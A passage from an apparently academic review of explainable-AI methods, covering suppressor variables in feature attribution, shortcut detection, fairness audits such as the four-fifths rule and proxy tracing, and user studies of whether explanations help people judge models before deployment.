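But the model does use age, and an auditor should know that. If a hospital left the age field empty and its software filled in the average, the model's accuracy would drop from 100% to 67%. Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can matter for debugging, but they argue that nobody can interpret that influence without knowing how the features are correlated. They suggest highlighting only features that both influence the model and are associated with the outcome. That would protect the doctor but hide the model's dependence on age from the auditor. It would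 be better to report separately that the model gives age a weight of −1 and that age has no association with the disease.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. If someone edits the young, ill patient's age to "old" and leaves the blood pressure alone, the output goes from 1 to −3 and the model classifies the patient as healthy. If the patient really grew old, their blood pressure would also rise, to 3, and the output would stay at 1. Haufe and colleagues mean the second kind of change when they say the model does not vary with x2, and they question whether such a model can be said to "use" the feature. Janzing and colleagues mean the first kind, because they want to explain the computation. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader can't tell from a score labelled "importance of age" which kind of change it refers to.

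### Which methods fail the requirement

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives algebraically how popular methods behave on a slightly more general version of the two-feature problem. LIME, gradients, integrated gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to the suppressor. At some noise levels, the suppressor's weight in the best model is more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not reliably exclude the suppressor.

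Both versions of Shapley values from the previous section also fail. For the young, ill patient, attribution by conditional expectation gives 0.5 to age, which has no bearing on the disease, and 0.5 to blood pressure. A counterfactual explanation has the same fault, because the smallest change that brings this patient to the model's dividing line is to lower blood pressure by 0.5 and raise age by 0.5.

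Pattern, one of the few methods that passed, replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the example the output equals z, so age gets Cov(d, z) = 0 and blood pressure gets Cov(z + d, z) = 1. All the methods that passed use the correlations in the data, but that isn't enough to pass, since attribution by conditional expectation also uses them and fails.

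Choosing a simpler model, as Rudin recommends, does not help here. The model x1 − x2 is already very simple, and anyone reading it can see the weight of −1 on x2. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) finds the same problem in additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and are often considered easy to interpret.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested explanation methods on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. A signal that separated the two classes appeared in the two left corners of the images, and a disturbance unrelated to the classes appeared in the two upper corners. They measured how often a method ranked a relevant pixel above an irrelevant one, where guessing scores 0.5. Even when the classifier was almost perfect, LIME and two permutation methods scored only about 0.6. The permutation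 methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which had only the disturbance, than to the lower left corner, which had only the signal.

Pattern's score of close to 1 was expected, because Pattern measures association and the benchmark counts association as the right answer. The low scores of the other methods are more informative, but they come from artificial linear data, and Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in real applications is hard to estimate.

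### Why deletion tests reward the failure

In a deletion test, a large drop in accuracy after removing the top-ranked features is supposed to show that the explanation is faithful. In the example, replacing everyone's age with the average cuts accuracy from 100% to 67%, and doing the same to blood pressure cuts it to 50%. By this test, age is important, and a method that gave it a score of zero would appear to have missed an important feature. Some versions of the test retrain the model after each deletion, but that makes no difference here, because 67% is also the best that any model can do with blood pressure alone.

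Haufe and colleagues point out that these tests share a weakness with the methods they are meant to check. Shapley values, for instance, are also calculated from the effects of adding and removing features. A deletion test is good evidence that a model depends on a feature, but a doctor cannot use it to learn whether the feature has anything to do with the disease.

### Can an attribution reveal a shortcut?

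A confounder influences both a feature and the outcome, so the feature predicts the outcome for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. In a well-known case from 2019, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures given to a model that distinguished horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and many researchers took the highlighting as proof that attributions can reveal such shortcuts.

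Haufe and colleagues argue that these feature attribution methods cannot identify confounded features. To do so, a method must at least recognise that a feature is associated with the outcome, but these methods also mark suppressors as important, which help the model only by removing noise from other features. For example, they might highlight a watermark that is equally common in both classes, because the model has to subtract it from the image. An engineer should stop a model from relying on a confounded watermark, but should let it keep subtracting a harmless one, because this improves the model.

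In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this on 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with it on half of each, and a third without any watermark. The first group learned to rely on the watermark. Its networks ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time on similar test images, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

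The scores from the five attribution methods hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the test picture had a watermark, and about the average when it did not. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or harmless in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detecting filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

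Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to whatever stands out in a picture, largely regardless of the model. That may be too strong for the third group. Those networks had been trained without watermarks, and their performance fell from 90% to 85% on the pictures where most dogs had one, so some of the importance the maps gave the watermark was probably accurate. But the comparison between the first two groups is strong evidence that these maps cannot distinguish a shortcut from a harmless mark. Changing how often the watermark appeared in the test pictures exposed the shortcut easily.

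### Features that matter only in combination

The requirement has its own weakness, which shows up in one of the methods built to satisfy it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to complex models with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a simple model around one case, as LIME does, then scores each feature by its covariance with that simple model's output among similar cases.

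They illustrate it with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and an outcome that is positive when the signals have the same sign. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, which makes x3 a suppressor. LIME gave x3 substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none and assigned importance to x1 and x2 instead. PatternLocal's answer is sensible, but it violates the requirement. Whatever the value of x1, s2 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so x1 on its own has no association with the outcome, and the same is true of x2. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out highlighting any of the three features, even though together they determine the outcome.

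On a benchmark of images with hidden shapes, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on the harder tasks. But plain edge filters did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate against smooth background noise. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to each case it explains, and Gjølbye and colleagues call its maps "suggestive rather than definitive".

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, but show that looking at features together brings suppressors back. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 129 suggests diabetes after 10 grams, but is normal for a healthy person after 110 grams. At a given reading, diabetes is less likely if the patient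 ate more carbohydrate, so ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective against it.

Their remedy is to observe the feature under study but set the others by intervention. Breakfast then gets no importance, because forcing glucose to a certain value reveals nothing about whether the patient has diabetes. This method requires knowing how the variables cause one another, which usually takes expert knowledge. The scores also describe how the features relate to the disease itself, so they suit a scientist better than an auditor examining a particular model.

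### The requirement and the college example

At the lender whose applicants from the women's college carried heavy debts, graduates of the college defaulted more often, so "Refused because of college attended" meets the requirement. The requirement rules out features unrelated to the outcome, but a proxy is usually related to it.

At the lender with skewed records, the answer depends on whether the outcome is actual or recorded late payment. Suppose past borrowers had the same mix of colleges and genders as the 1,000 applicants, and 10% of every group paid late, but staff recorded 10% of the men's loans and 20% of the women's as late. In the records, 20% of graduates of the women's college paid late, compared with about 14% of everyone else. Attending the college is therefore associated with recorded late payment but not with actual late payment. An auditor normally has only the records,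 and would conclude from them that the explanation passes again.

This is consistent with the view of Haufe and colleagues, who present association as a necessary but not sufficient condition. They say that one must separately use knowledge of how the data arose to establish whether a feature is confounded or a genuine cause or effect of the outcome.

If the auditor has the applicants' genders and adds gender to the list of features, Pattern does better than the requirement it satisfies. It gives the college a score of 0.16 and gender a score of 0.10, even though gender is not an input to the lender's model. But the 0.10 is only the difference in refusal rates, 40% for women and 0% for men, multiplied by the variance of gender, 0.25, so an auditor with that information could simply compare the refusal rates.

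## The view that overseers should test outcomes instead of reading reasons

An overseer can compare refusal rates using only the lender's decisions and the applicants' genders, without an explanation of the model. Several critics of explainable AI think overseers should rely more on such direct checks. They distrust after-the-fact explanations that a second method generates for a model too complex to read, though they disagree about what should replace them.

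### The case against after-the-fact explanations

Rudin wants to replace unreadable models with readable ones. If a surrogate agrees with a model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who cannot tell which ones has little reason to trust any of them. Rudin offers an alternative to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. It consists of three rules that an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They are about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use an unreadable model when an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder proposal would only require developers to report how accurate a readable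 model would be.

In medicine, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection from bias that their supporters expect in the care of individual patients. One reason is what *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) calls the interpretability gap. A heat map shows which part of a lung scan mattered but not what about it mattered, so doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead, including checks that a system does not disproportionately harm marginalised groups. Supporters of validation point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because randomised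 trials showed that they work.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that an explainer whose interests oppose the reader's has no incentive to give an explanation that reveals discrimination. A lender explaining a refusal to an applicant may be in this position. An outside examiner must be able to run the model to check whether an explanation matches it. But an examiner who can run the model can also test its decisions directly, so Bordt and colleagues consider the explanation redundant. They still see a use for explanations in debugging and research, where the explainer and the reader share the same goals.

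An honest explanation can still help an examiner who tests outcomes. A model may have dozens of features, and if the explanation names the college, the examiner can test that feature first. But the examiner should treat the explanation only as a lead, because a misleading one could point to the wrong feature or to none.

### Explanations that fit some groups worse than others

Average fidelity can also hide poor explanations for particular groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained models to predict income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They explained each model with four popular methods and measured fidelity separately by sex or race.

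The largest shortfall was in LIME's explanations of a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, where fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For the income network, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The gaps were much smaller for simpler models. With logistic regression, no group's fidelity was more than 2 points below LIME's average. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but it did when it used fewer, as explanations meant for people often do.

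The worst-served group is not always the minority. The income figures imply that it was men, who make up about two-thirds of that dataset.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that differences in fidelity between groups can distort an audit. Suppose the lender's model is explained with the surrogate "accept everyone". The surrogate's fidelity is 80% overall, but 100% for men and 60% for women. It overstates women's acceptance rate by 40 points and men's by none, so it hides the whole 40-point gap in acceptance rates. In general, the error in the estimated gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors.

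One likely cause of the gaps in fidelity is that the features reveal each person's group. Restricting the intensive-care data to ten features that carried little information about sex reduced the gaps for surrogates of the whole model to 0.6 points or less. Retraining the explanations to do better on hard cases or small groups helped on some datasets but not on others.

They also simulated law-school admissions and estimated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. They took their assumptions about how people use explanations from a different task, so this number is only a rough guess.

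### Measuring the gap

The simplest test of outcomes is the acceptance ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate divided by the advantaged group's. The lender accepts 60% of women and 100% of men, so its ratio is 0.60. US federal hiring guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, note that developers of fair algorithms often use this threshold to judge whether a tool complies with discrimination law. In their example, acceptance rates of 67% for Black applicants and 90% for white applicants give a ratio of 0.74, which is below the threshold.

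The ratio is unreliable for small groups. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of women and 80% of men in the long run. In a sample of ten women and ten men, the ratio of the women's acceptance rate to the men's would fall below 0.80 about 16% of the time by chance. With 500 of each, this would almost never happen. The opposite error is also possible. A lender that accepted 74% of 500 women and 90% of 500 men would pass with a ratio of 0.82, even though such a difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

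*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* finds that both kinds of error can be large. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* finds in simulations that adding a statistical significance test removes many false alarms. The guidelines allow smaller differences to count if they are both statistically and practically significant. An auditor should therefore report the ratio along with its uncertainty and the number of people in each group.

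### Tracing the gap to a proxy

To find out whether a proxy produces the gap, an auditor can first try to predict the protected attribute from the features. At the lender, guessing "woman" for graduates of the women's college and "man" for everyone else is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. The auditor should also try predicting the attribute from all the features together.

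Sharma provides a formula for deciding when one feature reveals too much. If a group makes up a share π of applicants, and B is the multiplier on the odds of membership that the auditor will tolerate, the cut-off is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the cut-off is only 37% for a group that is 3% of the population. For women at the lender, the cut-off is 95%, which the women's college exceeds at 100%. For a numerical feature, such as length of credit history, the auditor divides the range into bands and checks each one. Narrower bands can help the auditor find smaller clusters of one group, but they also produce more false alarms.

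To test whether the college causes the gap, and doesn't just reveal gender, the auditor can remove the college's influence and see whether the acceptance ratio changes, or compare women and men who attended the same kind of college.

| Step | Result at the lender | Data needed | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare acceptance rates | Ratio of 0.60 | Decisions and genders | None |
| Predict gender from college | 70% correct | Colleges and genders | None |
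| Set every college to "coeducational" and rerun the model | Ratio rises to 1.00 | All features and genders | Ability to run it |
| Retrain the model without the college | Depends on the other features | Training data and genders | Training code |
| Compare women and men from the same kind of college | No gap at coeducational colleges, no men to compare at the women's college | Decisions, colleges and genders | None |

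Rerunning the current model shows what it relies on, but retraining is needed to show whether deleting a feature would solve the problem. The two tests can give different answers. If the application form also records membership of the alumnae association, a model retrained without the deleted feature could refuse the association's members instead, and the ratio would stay at 0.60.

According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner must at least know the model's inputs and be able to run it on chosen cases. Full access adds the source code and training data, which are needed to retrain the model. They warn that even with full access, examining a system built by a large team may take more staff and time than an examiner has.

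The settlement with the student lender Earnest shows why such tests matter. According to *No AI Law?*, an article by the law firm Hudson Cook, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected to Earnest's alleged failure to test how its use of public data on college default rates affected different groups, not to the data themselves. Earnest agreed to stop using the rates.

Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of removing it, for instance by capping the length of credit history so that very long histories no longer reveal an applicant's age. A more general version uses the other features to calculate a correction for each applicant. In tests on synthetic and public data, the adjusted features revealed less about group membership, and models that used them predicted better than models that dropped the features.

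### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Every step in the table requires the applicants' genders. Lenders rarely observe protected attributes such as race, partly for legal reasons, and usually estimate them from details like surname and address.

Errors in these estimates can hide a gap or exaggerate it. Suppose an auditor guesses applicants' gender and mislabels a random 30% of each gender. The apparent acceptance rates would be 72% for women and 88% for men, so the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.82 and the lender would pass. If the auditor instead guessed gender from the college, everyone labeled a woman would be an applicant the lender had refused, and the ratio would be zero.

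*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds both kinds of error in audits that use estimated race, and recommends treating their results as a diagnostic aid instead of a definitive measure of discrimination.

Keeping the estimated probabilities, instead of assigning each person to the most likely group, can help in estimating gaps between groups. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on 30,162 census records by hiding people's race and estimating it from features such as occupation and native region. In the comparison where the data were most informative, the estimated gap in the share of high earners was 3.4 percentage points, close to the 2.8 points calculated from recorded race. But the standard error was 1.7 points, so even this favourable result was imprecise.

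### A readable model that still had a gap

Amsterdam tried both the sceptics' remedies when it built a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that people can inspect, and tested its outcomes for different groups. None of the model's 15 features was a protected attribute, although the designers knew that some could be proxies for one.

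*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that the first version of the model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. If not being flagged counts as acceptance, the acceptance rate for non-Dutch applicants was 0.72 times the rate for Dutch applicants, below the four-fifths threshold.

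The city gave some training cases more weight and others less, which in tests removed much of the bias against applicants with a migration background. But in a live pilot between June and August 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Amsterdam shelved the model that November. Outcome tests detected bias before and after the correction but did not explain why it reversed.

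This audit also shows a practical way to provide access. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, as Rudin argues, but someone must first suspect the right feature. The lender's model is a single readable rule, "refuse graduates of the women's college", and its wording at least suggests a link to gender. Nothing in the wording of the three rules for predicting arrests suggests a link to race, although age and criminal history correlate with it. Using a readable model avoids the risk that a surrogate will name the wrong feature, but the model's own features can still be proxies.

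### What a gap does not show

The acceptance ratio is 0.60 both at the lender with skewed records and at the lender whose applicants carried heavy debts. An overseer needs accurate information about who repaid to tell the two cases apart. Once the model refuses every graduate of the women's college, the lender stops collecting that information about them. Explanations do not supply the missing information. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that observational data cannot establish even whether the explanations are fair without assumptions about causes.

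In Amsterdam, the published error rates imply that city staff judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones worth investigating. If those judgements were correct, part of the gap in how often the two groups were flagged reflected a real difference. But the city admitted that the judgements were open to subjective interpretation, so they may have contained the same bias the audit was meant to detect.

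The result also depends on how bias is measured. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the model flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. But 39.60% of the flags for Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.33% for non-Dutch ones, which suggests the opposite. Reweighting narrowed the first gap and widened the second. The city had to choose a measure by judging what was fair, because this could not be determined from the data. It chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

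A refused applicant also learns little about their own case from a test of outcomes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tries to fix this by auditing individual decisions, which requires only the ability to run the model. But the auditor must first separate protected features from "merit" features. The paper's test on criminal records treated race as protected and age and prior offences as merit, even though both can be proxies for race.

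Holm raises a similar objection to relying on validation alone in medicine. Suppose a well-validated system recommends a double mastectomy. Its accuracy gives the doctor reason to take the recommendation seriously, but the patient also needs to know why this treatment is likely to work better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient should make together. This is a good argument for giving the patient medical reasons, but a list of the features the model used may not supply them.

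## Whether explanations help people decide if a system should be deployed

An approver has to judge a system before it has decided any real cases. The developer can usually supply accuracy figures, but these come from data similar to the model's training data. If the model has learned a shortcut that works in that data, the figures will still look good. Explanations are supposed to reveal such shortcuts, and in some experiments they did.

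### The classifier that looked for snow

The best-known success comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

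Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from the wolf-husky classifier. Eight were right, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered again after seeing the same images with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had mattered most to the prediction.

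| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The two errors were also a strong hint, which is probably why 12 students suspected the snow from the start. But a second look alone is unlikely to have raised that number from 12 to 25.

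Another of their experiments was closer to the choice an approver faces. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first relied partly on author names and message headers, which identify the newsgroup but are useless elsewhere. The researchers trained the second on data from which they had removed many such features.

| | Accuracy on similar posts | Accuracy on religious and atheist websites |
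|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Second classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The first of the two classifiers was more accurate on posts similar to its training data, but the second did better on websites. An approver who saw only the accuracy on similar posts would therefore choose the wrong classifier. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning usually chose the second after seeing explanations of up to six words for each of six posts. In a follow-up, workers marked words that the first classifier should not use, and it did better on the websites after being retrained without them.

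These successes came from ordinary people as well as students. In each case, though, the fault was obvious once the explanation showed it, because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf and that an author's name does not make a post Christian.

### A perfect match that names a different feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani studied the opposite situation, in which a model is unacceptable but its explanation looks acceptable. Their proof that this can happen with perfect fidelity uses two features, x1, which the reader wants the model to use, and x2, which the reader does not want it to use. Both follow a standard normal distribution and they are perfectly correlated, so each person has the same value on both. The model outputs 1 if x2 ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The explanation is the rule "1 if x1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0". This rule matches the model's output for everyone, but it names only x1, which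 the model ignores.

Features are rarely perfectly correlated. If the correlation is r, a standard formula gives the share of people for whom the two rules agree:

P(agree) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, we can write x2 = r·x1 + √(1 − r²)·e, where e is a standard normal variable independent of x1, and plot each person at the point (x1, e). The points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 cross there at an angle of arccos(r), and the rules disagree only in the two wedges with that angle. Those wedges take up 2·arccos(r) of the circle's 2π, so the rules agree with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals the expression above.

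The rules agree for 66.7% of people at a correlation of 0.5, 85.6% at 0.9 and 95.5% at 0.99. Reaching 98.2%, the fidelity of one explanation in the bail experiment below, would require a correlation of 0.998. So a single substitute feature will seldom give a surrogate very high fidelity in this setting. But a surrogate can achieve higher fidelity by combining several features, each only loosely related to the one it leaves out. High fidelity is also easy to reach when one output is rare. If a lender refuses 2% of its applicants, the rule "accept everyone" has a fidelity of 98%.

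### The bail experiment

To test whether such explanations change people's decisions, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who all knew at least something about how US judges decide on bail. The students looked at 37 features of defendants and said which a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were the top features to leave out, and the top ones to use were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

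The researchers built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but not jail terms or failures to appear. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether a defendant would flee or commit a new crime. Because the model consisted of readable rules, they could show it to some students and find out whether people would accept it if they knew how it worked. They also prepared three surrogate explanations of the model, choosing each one to include or omit particular features.

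The main test had 41 participants. Each saw either the model or one explanation, together with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The researchers told them beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
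| The model itself | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. The students' written reasons confirm that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The warning that an explanation might name the wrong features did not prevent this. It did not identify which features were missing.

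The percentages imply about ten people in each group: 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10, and 7 of 8 or 8 of 9. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 10% and 70%, even in groups this small. The difference between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people, so it is weak evidence that adding the features students wanted made them more trusting.

The participants were also all students, with no responsibility for real defendants. The researchers selected the explanations to mislead, so the experiment shows what a dishonest vendor could achieve. It doesn't measure how often an honest vendor would mislead people by accident. That could happen, though, because the three explanations differed in fidelity by at most 1.6 percentage points. Software that ranks surrogates by fidelity would give similar scores to one that mentions race and one that doesn't.

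The rules in the last row's explanation agreed with the model on 98.2% of defendants. Students who accepted those rules but would have rejected the model were objecting to the model's reasons, since the two made almost identical decisions. If the model's decisions harm one racial group, the rules' decisions probably do too.

The remaining six students could question the explanation tool instead of reading one fixed explanation. If they asked how the model treated defendants of different races, for example, the tool gave separate rules for each race. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample, and the method depends on asking about the right feature. Most people would think to ask about race in a bail model, but fewer would think to ask about women's colleges in a lender's model.

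### Seeing a fault and rejecting the model

People who notice that an explanation looks wrong do not always reject the model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps of the areas that mattered, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

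One model had learned to rely on the background of the image. With each of three kinds of heat map, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Yet only two of the maps led participants to rate this model lower than a sound one, with a median of 2 compared with 4. With the third map, the median was 3 for both models. Even with the two better maps, some participants recommended the faulty model.

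Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The heat maps contributed little. This is a problem when explanations are confounded, because a model that relies on a shortcut can predict correctly on every case the approver tests.

### Faults that people were not told to look for

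Approvers do not usually know in advance which signals a model may have learned to rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three kinds of signal in training images: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class, so a model could learn to use it as a shortcut. To check whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this changed its answer to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

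They then asked 200 people to rate, on the same scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on a planted signal and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
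|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not told about the signals, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale and not a rejection. Only people who were told about the signals and saw concept scores rated it lower, at 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective when people did not know what to look for.

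The medians leave some doubt about how much the information helped. With concept scores, people rated the faulty model one point below the sound one whether or not they had been told, so telling them may have made them stricter with both models. People who were told but saw no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, so differences of one point are not very reliable here. It is safer to conclude that explanations made people hesitate over a faulty model but seldom led them to reject it.

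Their technical tests show why prior suspicion matters for concept scores. The analyst chooses which concepts to score. When they scored anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, for models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, the scores did not detectably differ between a model that relied on the hospital tag and one that did not. Only a score for the tag itself revealed the problem. Scoring the blur did not reveal the problem even when they knew the blur was there.

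An analyst can use heat maps without naming a concept, but must look at an image that contains the signal. The maps also gave false alarms. On X-rays with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, one common method scored 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the model that did not. With scores this close, an approver could easily reject the sound model by mistake. Clark and colleagues found the same weakness in their later experiment with watermarks, described earlier.

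*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view. It proposes a way to measure how well explanation methods can detect unknown signals, and its title includes the claim that some "may be effective". But even if a method produces different explanations for sound and faulty models, an approver may not notice a problem, because they typically have one model and no sound copy to compare it with.

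### Data scientists and planted problems

Professional experience helps less than one might expect. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone had a high income. Some examined it with SHAP, while others had an additive model they could read directly. The task included six common problems with data and models. Participants found 2.5 of them on average, even though expressing any confusion or suspicion, or asking for more tests, counted as finding one.

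In one of the problems, two features were correlated because the data recorded education twice, once in words and once as a number. This split the credit for education between them, so each looked less important than education really was. Only three of the 11 noticed the problem.

In another case, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38, and the charts showed this jump. Four participants noticed a problem. Another saw the jump and could not explain it, but trusted the chart and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

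Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and gave some of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as people with the correct charts did. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave favourable ratings.

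One participant with a rearranged chart wrote that a married, white person with a college education would have a high income, "which makes actual sense". Like the law students in the bail experiment, this participant judged the explanation by what they already believed. But the students objected to race as a reason because they were thinking about whether a court should use it, while the participant was thinking about whether race predicts income and treated it as an ordinary fact.

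More encouragingly, people with more experience of machine learning gave lower deployment ratings. People who had the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who had SHAP, and were more suspicious of the model when the names were wrong. This somewhat supports Rudin's case for readable models. Even so, seeing nonsensical charts did not make them significantly less willing to deploy the model. The survey may exaggerate this willingness, since nobody would suffer from a bad answer.

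### Recent studies of people looking for bias

In newer experiments, researchers ask people directly whether a model is biased. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran studies with 818 people who were not experts in machine learning. Participants used charts from LIME, SHAP and three other tools to judge models that approved or refused loans. The better a chart helped them understand a biased model, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted the model. This is good evidence that explanations do not simply make people trust any model they are shown.

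However, Kaufman and colleagues also raised trust by changing the chart's design without changing the model's bias. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for making the model less biased. An approver who relies on a vendor's charts should still be wary of this effect, because the vendor chooses the design.

One of their questions about bias was whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors". People can answer that by reading the feature names, which works well for a feature like gender but less well for one like college. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) also reports that when people judged how far a hate-speech classifier relied on racial bias, some methods of highlighting influential words helped them detect it. Text may be a favourable case, because a highlighted word can refer directly to a racial group.

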